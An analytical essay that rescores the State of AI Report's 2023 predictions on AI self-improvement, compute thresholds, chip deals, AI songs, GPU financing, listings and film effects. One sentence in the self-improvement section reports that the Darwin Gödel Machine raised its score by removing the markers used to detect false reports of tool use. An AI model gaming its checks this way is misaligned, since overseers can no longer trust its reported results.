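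One example from the window is *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (August 2024), in which Hu, Lu and Clune had a language model write the code for new agents, test them and draw on an archive of earlier attempts. The best agents beat hand-designed ones by about 14 percentage points on a set of maths problems. But the program that designed them never changed, so it improved other agents, not itself.

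AlphaProof came closer. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a second system for geometry had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and DeepMind trained it on the proofs it got right. It also continued training on variations of the contest problems while working on them. This is self-improvement in a plain sense, and the result was far ahead of earlier systems. A lenient judge could have given the prediction a partial. The argument for keeping the NO is that AlphaProof searched for proofs in a closed formal system, whereas the prediction's examples were big-budget games, tool use and science.

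Two systems from 2025 each satisfy half of the prediction. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. It tests each new version on programming tasks, archives the versions that work, and picks the next one to modify from that archive. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%, with no change to the underlying language model. This is the kind of self-improvement the prediction described, but 50% was not the state of the art. According to the AI Futures Project, the best score on the standard version of the test that summer was 74.5%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.1, an ordinary new model. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine also raised its score without solving the problem, by removing the markers its makers used to detect false reports of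 tool use.

By contrast, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced the same month, achieved record-breaking results with almost no help from improvements to itself. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each change, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also improved on the best known answer to about a fifth of the more than 50 open mathematical problems it was tested on. It sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of Google models it runs on, but this cut training time by only 1%.

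By 2026 most of the evidence was about AI speeding up research as a whole, which is hard to measure. In a randomised trial in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Later surveys found large gains, but these were also based on people's own estimates. METR (2026) cites self-reported speed-ups of about four times from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview and about two times from METR's own work, and urges caution with both. Only four of 18 people in Anthropic's survey thought that the model could replace a junior researcher, even with three months of work on the software around it.

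In November 2026 OpenAI released a less subjective record, the pretraining loss of its models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to these figures, leaving out one internal model, and found a sharp bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

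AI-assisted research could produce such a bend, but so could ordinary causes. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years and then released the backlog all at once, together with two years of human research. This fits the timing, and the loss figures alone can't rule it out. The gains from a backlog would end once it ran out, unlike those from a real feedback loop. Either way, a company's loss curve doesn't show an agent beating a record, which is what the 2023 prediction was about.

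The State of AI Report's newer predictions are easier to check. For 2027 it predicts that an autonomous AI team will beat "human-led model research on equal time and compute", with the AI setting its own agenda. It also predicts that some agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after working for customers for a month, without any change to its underlying model. Both predictions include a comparison that the 2023 wording lacked, although the first doesn't specify which human team the AI has to beat.

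### Training scale and self-improvement as safety questions

Eighteen days after the 2023 edition came out, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations in a training run) and share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that threshold. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a training run at the threshold would cost about $190 million, so a billion-dollar run would be far above it. If prediction 5 had come true, the rule would have applied to at least one model within its first year.

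President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, the earliest model that Epoch AI estimates to be above the order's reporting threshold, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. xAI did much of the training while the order was in force, but no federal rule required it to report the model by the time of the release. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which at least 33 models had passed by Epoch AI's count.

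A limit based on computation works only while more computation is the main way to get a more capable model. GPT-5 was already an exception, and self-improving systems would create more exceptions, since an agent that finds a better training method can raise capability without a larger training run. Such systems would also leave less time for oversight, because a safety test that takes three months is nearly useless when the next model is two months away.

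This is why Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure. Companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this much better than measuring computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

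Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he had reservations about using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much AI research they can do on their own.

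## Deals, listings, charts and film credits: the five market and media predictions

Company announcements, music charts and film credits can settle the other five predictions. On a strict reading, the chip company and AI-generated song predictions should be scored NO instead of YES. The State of AI Report was right to score the film effects prediction YES, but it didn't cite the films that justify that score. The partial for an AI listing and the NO for GPU debt funds are also acceptable, although the report's reason for the listing score is weak and its reason for the debt fund score is wrong.

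### The chip company that nobody bought

Prediction 10 was that a large AI company, such as OpenAI, would acquire a company making chips for inference. The scorecard lists no acquisition as evidence. Benaich and Chalmers wrote that Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums "to do this", and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were improving their own chips. Neither is an acquisition, so it matters that the 2024 deck broadened the prediction by adding the words "or builds". The State of AI Report now displays the longer wording as the 2023 prediction, with a note about the change, although Benaich and Chalmers had promised never to edit a prediction.

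If in-house chips count, the prediction with the extra words was already true when it was made. Google had been running inference on its own chips since 2015, and Benaich had included a slide in the same 2023 edition on large cloud companies developing their own inference hardware, with Meta's first in-house chip as the example. Altman's fundraising doesn't fulfil the prediction, because talking to investors about chips is neither buying a chip company nor building one.

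The 2024 edition described a better candidate elsewhere but left it off the scorecard. On 11 July 2024, within the prediction's window, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank completed its acquisition of Graphcore, a British designer of AI processors. *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute* (Toon, 2024) announced that Graphcore would become a wholly owned subsidiary and keep its name.

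SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore still fails the original wording, mainly because Graphcore was not focused on inference. It sold its processors for both training and running models, and Orrick's *UK AI Chip Designer Graphcore Acquired by SoftBank Group* (2024), from the law firm that advised Graphcore, describes them as designed for AI and machine learning. The 2024 edition gives an example of an inference-focused company in Groq, an American start-up whose processor is "designed solely for AI inference tasks". SoftBank is also a doubtful fit as the buyer. It is large and controls the chip designer Arm, but in 2024 it was an investor in AI and telecoms rather than a developer like OpenAI that needed cheaper inference for its own models.

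The State of AI Report could still have defended a partial mark by citing Graphcore as the right trend with the wrong actor. On a strict reading, the mark is NO. Changing it to NO would lower the report's score for its 2018–2024 Hardware predictions, already one of its weakest subjects, from 44% to 31%.

The Graphcore purchase fits two older predictions much better. In 2021 the authors predicted that a large technology company or chip maker would buy one of five AI chip start-ups, with Graphcore listed first. In 2022 they predicted that a well-known chip start-up would close or sell for less than half its last valuation. Investors had valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion in 2020. The 2024 edition gives a rumoured sale price of $600–700 million, while *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (Shilov, 2024) cites press reports of $400 million or $500 million. Even the highest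 figure is only a quarter of the old valuation. Both predictions had already received a NO, because the sale came 21 months too late for the 2021 prediction and nine months too late for the 2022 one. The authors' accuracy page still refers to "semiconductor consolidation that never closed", which overlooks the Graphcore sale.

Large companies have since spent much more on chip designers, though not quite as the State of AI Report predicted. SoftBank Group agreed in March 2025 to pay $6.5 billion for Ampere, which makes general-purpose server processors. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders. Groq was the kind of target the report predicted, but the buyer was the dominant chip maker, and the deal left Groq nominally independent.

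### The song that missed the charts

Prediction 9 was that an AI-generated song would enter either the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 (the main American singles chart) or "the Spotify Top Hits 2024". The State of AI Report marked it YES because this "had already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve". It added that another AI-generated song had reached number 27 in Germany.

"Heart on My Sleeve" never entered the Hot 100. An anonymous producer called Ghostwriter977 wrote the song, used AI to make the vocals sound like Drake and the Weeknd, and released it on 4 April 2023. Spotify removed it on 17 April, after Universal Music, both singers' record company, objected to it. By then it had over 600,000 streams on the platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023).

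American Songwriter reported that Luminate, which tracks music streams and sales, thought the song might reach a Billboard chart despite its removal. By Luminate's count, American streams rose from about 2,000 on the Friday to 652,000 on the Monday, for a total of 1.4 million over the four days. That was far short of the top ten, where songs usually get more than ten million streams a week, along with radio play.

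The second threshold is vaguer, since "Top Hits 2024" could mean one of Spotify's playlists or its list of the year's most-streamed songs. But "Heart on My Sleeve" could not be on either, because Spotify had deleted it in April 2023. The song also came out six months before the prediction, so if it had met the threshold, the prediction would have been about something that had already happened.

The German song, at least, charted within the prediction window. It is almost certainly "Verknallt in einen Talahon", a parody by the Austrian producer Josua Waghubinger, who records as Butterbro and made the music and vocals with the AI tool Udio. According to Guinness World Records' *First fully AI-generated track to enter a national music chart*, it entered the official German singles chart at number 48 on 15 August 2024, fell to 83 a week later and then dropped out. The authors' number 27 probably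 comes from a daily streaming chart, because they also wrote that the song spent "several days in the Top 50", and the official chart is weekly.

A German chart position meets neither threshold. On Spotify, the song spent seven days at number 3 on the global viral songs chart, but it had 7.5 million streams by late September, while the biggest songs of 2024 each had more than a billion.

The State of AI Report overlooked the only song from the prediction period that used AI and reached the American top ten. The Beatles' "Now and Then" entered the Hot 100 at number 7 in November 2023. Its producers used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home recording. The software recovered a real performance and generated nothing, so the song isn't "AI-generated" in any normal sense.

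| Song | What AI did | Released | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart on My Sleeve" | imitated two singers' voices | April 2023, before the window | not on the Hot 100 |
| "Now and Then" | isolated a recorded voice | November 2023 | 7 on the Hot 100 |
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon" | generated the music and vocals | July 2024 | 48 in Germany |

The mark should be NO, and this is the clearest error on the scorecard. The State of AI Report credited a song with a chart position it never reached, whereas the other doubtful marks depend on how a word is read. Even a partial mark would be too generous, because number 48 in Germany is far from the American top ten. Correcting the mark halves the report's 2018–2024 score on Media predictions, from 67% to 33%.

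AI-generated songs have since topped smaller charts. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, led Billboard's country downloads chart, as heise online's article *Walk My Walk* reported. Billboard knew the track was AI-generated and had counted at least five other AI acts on its charts in the preceding months, according to Mixmag Asia. In April 2026 another AI-generated song reached number one on the American and global iTunes charts, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). These charts count purchases, and few people still buy downloads, so a song can reach number one with modest sales.

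Chart compilers have also started to keep some of these songs out. Billboard withheld "I Run" because of a legal dispute, according to a statement quoted by DJROBBLOG. Some chart-watchers had expected the song to enter the Hot 100 in November 2025. In January 2026, a song that had topped Spotify's Swedish rankings was ineligible for Sweden's official chart because it was partly AI-made (Milmo, 2026, *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*). The outcome of a prediction about chart positions therefore now depends partly on the compilers' rules.

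### Loans against chips, and funds that make them

Prediction 8, that financial institutions would "launch GPU debt funds", was scored NO. The State of AI Report cited rumours of venture funds offering start-ups GPUs in exchange for shares, but said "we're yet to see anyone go down the debt route".

That was wrong, and the 2023 edition already contained the counterexample. Benaich reported there that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, had raised a $2.3 billion debt facility "(instead of equity)" to buy its chips. He suggested this might break the pattern of AI companies selling shares to pay for computing. The prediction looks like an extrapolation from that one deal.

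CoreWeave then borrowed again on a larger scale, announcing a $7.5 billion debt facility on 17 May 2024, in the middle of the prediction window. The investment firm Blackstone led the deal, and the other lenders included Carlyle and BlackRock. The facility was nearly seven times the $1.1 billion that CoreWeave had raised by selling shares earlier that month. In April, a smaller rival, Lambda, had announced a loan of up to $500 million, led by the Australian bank Macquarie and secured on Nvidia GPUs and the income from renting them out.

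In a typical loan of this kind, the borrower sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and holds the contracts with the customers who will use them. The lenders advance money as the subsidiary buys hardware, and the customers' payments go towards interest and repayment. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can claim both the chips and the contracts. The contracts are often the better security, because GPUs lose value quickly as newer ones come out. The loans therefore suit a company that already has large, reliable customers much better than a start-up that wants to train its first model.

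A fund manager first raises money from investors for a stated purpose, in this case lending against GPUs, and then looks for borrowers. Such a fund could lend to many small companies, including the start-ups that were giving up shares to pay for computing. CoreWeave's lenders included investment funds, but these were general credit funds that also made many other kinds of loans. Nobody is known to have launched a fund dedicated to GPU debt during the prediction window.

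The closest match to the prediction was a partnership that BlackRock, Microsoft and two other investors announced in September 2024. They wanted to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, spend up to $100 billion. But the money was for data centres and power supplies, and the partnership would own these assets instead of lending to the companies that used them.

The NO is correct only on a strict reading of the word "funds". The report's own rules would have allowed a partial score, since the trend was right and the lenders used a different vehicle. With billions of dollars already lent against GPUs, it is hard to see why this prediction got nothing when the one on election misuse got half a point.

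More specialised investment vehicles came later. By January 2026 Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by one of xAI's investors, was buying Nvidia chips and leasing them to xAI, with $3.5 billion of financing led by the investment firm Apollo. This is close to the prediction, although the fund leases chips and the State of AI Report had predicted funds that lend money.

### A filing in place of a listing

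Prediction 4 was that the market for technology IPOs would "unthaw" and that there would be at least one major listing of an AI-focused company, such as Databricks. The State of AI Report gave it a partial because private companies were still waiting for markets to settle, but the chip maker Cerebras had filed to go public. The scorecard also has a second change of wording, which looks like a slip: it replaces "Databricks" with "DBRX", an AI model that Databricks released in March 2024.

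The half point was awarded for Cerebras's filing, which was weak evidence that the company would list. Cerebras published its prospectus on 30 September 2024, ten days before the 2024 edition came out, and had sold no shares. There were also reasons to doubt that it would do so soon. Benaich and Chalmers reported that 87% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from one customer, G42, an AI company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. G42 was also an investor in Cerebras, and an American national security review of its stake delayed the listing. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately.

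Two companies that did list during the window fit the prediction better. Astera Labs, which makes chips that move data between GPUs and the rest of a server, listed on Nasdaq on 20 March 2024 and raised $713 million. Its shares rose 72% on the first day, largely because investors wanted companies that would benefit from spending on AI. Tempus AI listed in June and raised about $411 million. It is a weaker example because, although it uses AI to analyse medical data, most of its revenue came from genetic tests, mainly for cancer patients.

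Astera Labs' IPO reasonably counts as the "major" listing in the second part of the prediction. At $713 million, it was one of the larger American technology IPOs of the year. Databricks, the prediction's example, was a much bigger company. Investors had valued it at $43 billion in September 2023, about eight times Astera Labs' value at its offer price, but the prediction set no minimum size.

The first part is less clear. Reddit and the software company Rubrik also held large IPOs that spring, so the market was more active than the report's evidence suggests. The State of AI Report 2024 elsewhere calls the market "lifeless", which is too strong, but there was no general reopening, and Databricks and most other highly valued AI companies stayed private. Partial is therefore the right score, but because of Astera Labs rather than Cerebras. A judge who considered three large listings in five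 weeks a thaw could give a YES.

The kind of listing the State of AI Report predicted came about six months after the deadline, when CoreWeave went public in March 2025 and raised $1.5 billion. The Chinese model developers Z.ai and MiniMax went public in January 2026.

### Film effects, good and bad

Prediction 1 was that a "Hollywood-grade production" would use generative AI for visual effects. Benaich and Chalmers scored it YES, with the comment "Largely badly". They wrote in the 2024 edition that viewers had spotted AI-related mistakes "in the background of HBO and Netflix productions", and noted that the prediction had never said the output would be good.

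The State of AI Report didn't name the productions, but two well-known cases fit the description. In January 2024, viewers of HBO's *True Detective: Night Country* noticed garbled, apparently AI-made concert posters. The show's creator, Issa López, replied that this was deliberate because, in the story, a local kid had made the posters with AI. In April, viewers of the Netflix documentary *What Jennifer Did* noticed distorted hands and objects in photographs of its subject, Jennifer Pan. An executive producer said that the photographs of Pan were real and that the film-makers had changed only the backgrounds, to protect the person who supplied them.

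Neither is a good example of a visual effect. In film-making, the term normally means creating or altering moving images outside the live-action shoot, for instance by adding a creature or changing an actor's face. A poster on a wall is set decoration, and a retouched photograph in a documentary is closer to a doctored archive document. The State of AI Report rightly said that the quality of the output doesn't matter, but the work still has to be a visual effect. If these two productions were the only evidence, the mark would have to be NO.

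Two big-budget films from the prediction period provide much better evidence. For *Furiosa*, released in May 2024, the London company Metaphysic used AI to blend the face of the child actor Alyla Browne with that of Anya Taylor-Joy, who plays the same character as an adult. For *Alien: Romulus*, released in August, the company helped to recreate the face of Ian Holm, who had died in 2020, for an android character. Both films used a model trained on images of a real actor to generate new footage of a face, which is a generative AI visual effect by any usual definition. *Alien: Romulus* was later nominated for an Academy Award for its effects.

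The YES is therefore correct, but the prediction wasn't bold. Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* had premiered in June 2023, four months before the prediction, with a title sequence that an established effects studio made with generative AI. A title sequence is arguably not a visual effect, but this one showed that a major studio was already willing to put AI-generated images on screen.

Studios have since become more open about using the technology. In September 2024, just before the window closed, Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its catalogue of 20,000 titles, for storyboards at first and for visual effects later. In July 2025, Netflix said that its Argentine series *El Eternauta* included a shot of a collapsing building made with generative AI, the first such footage in the final version of a Netflix original.
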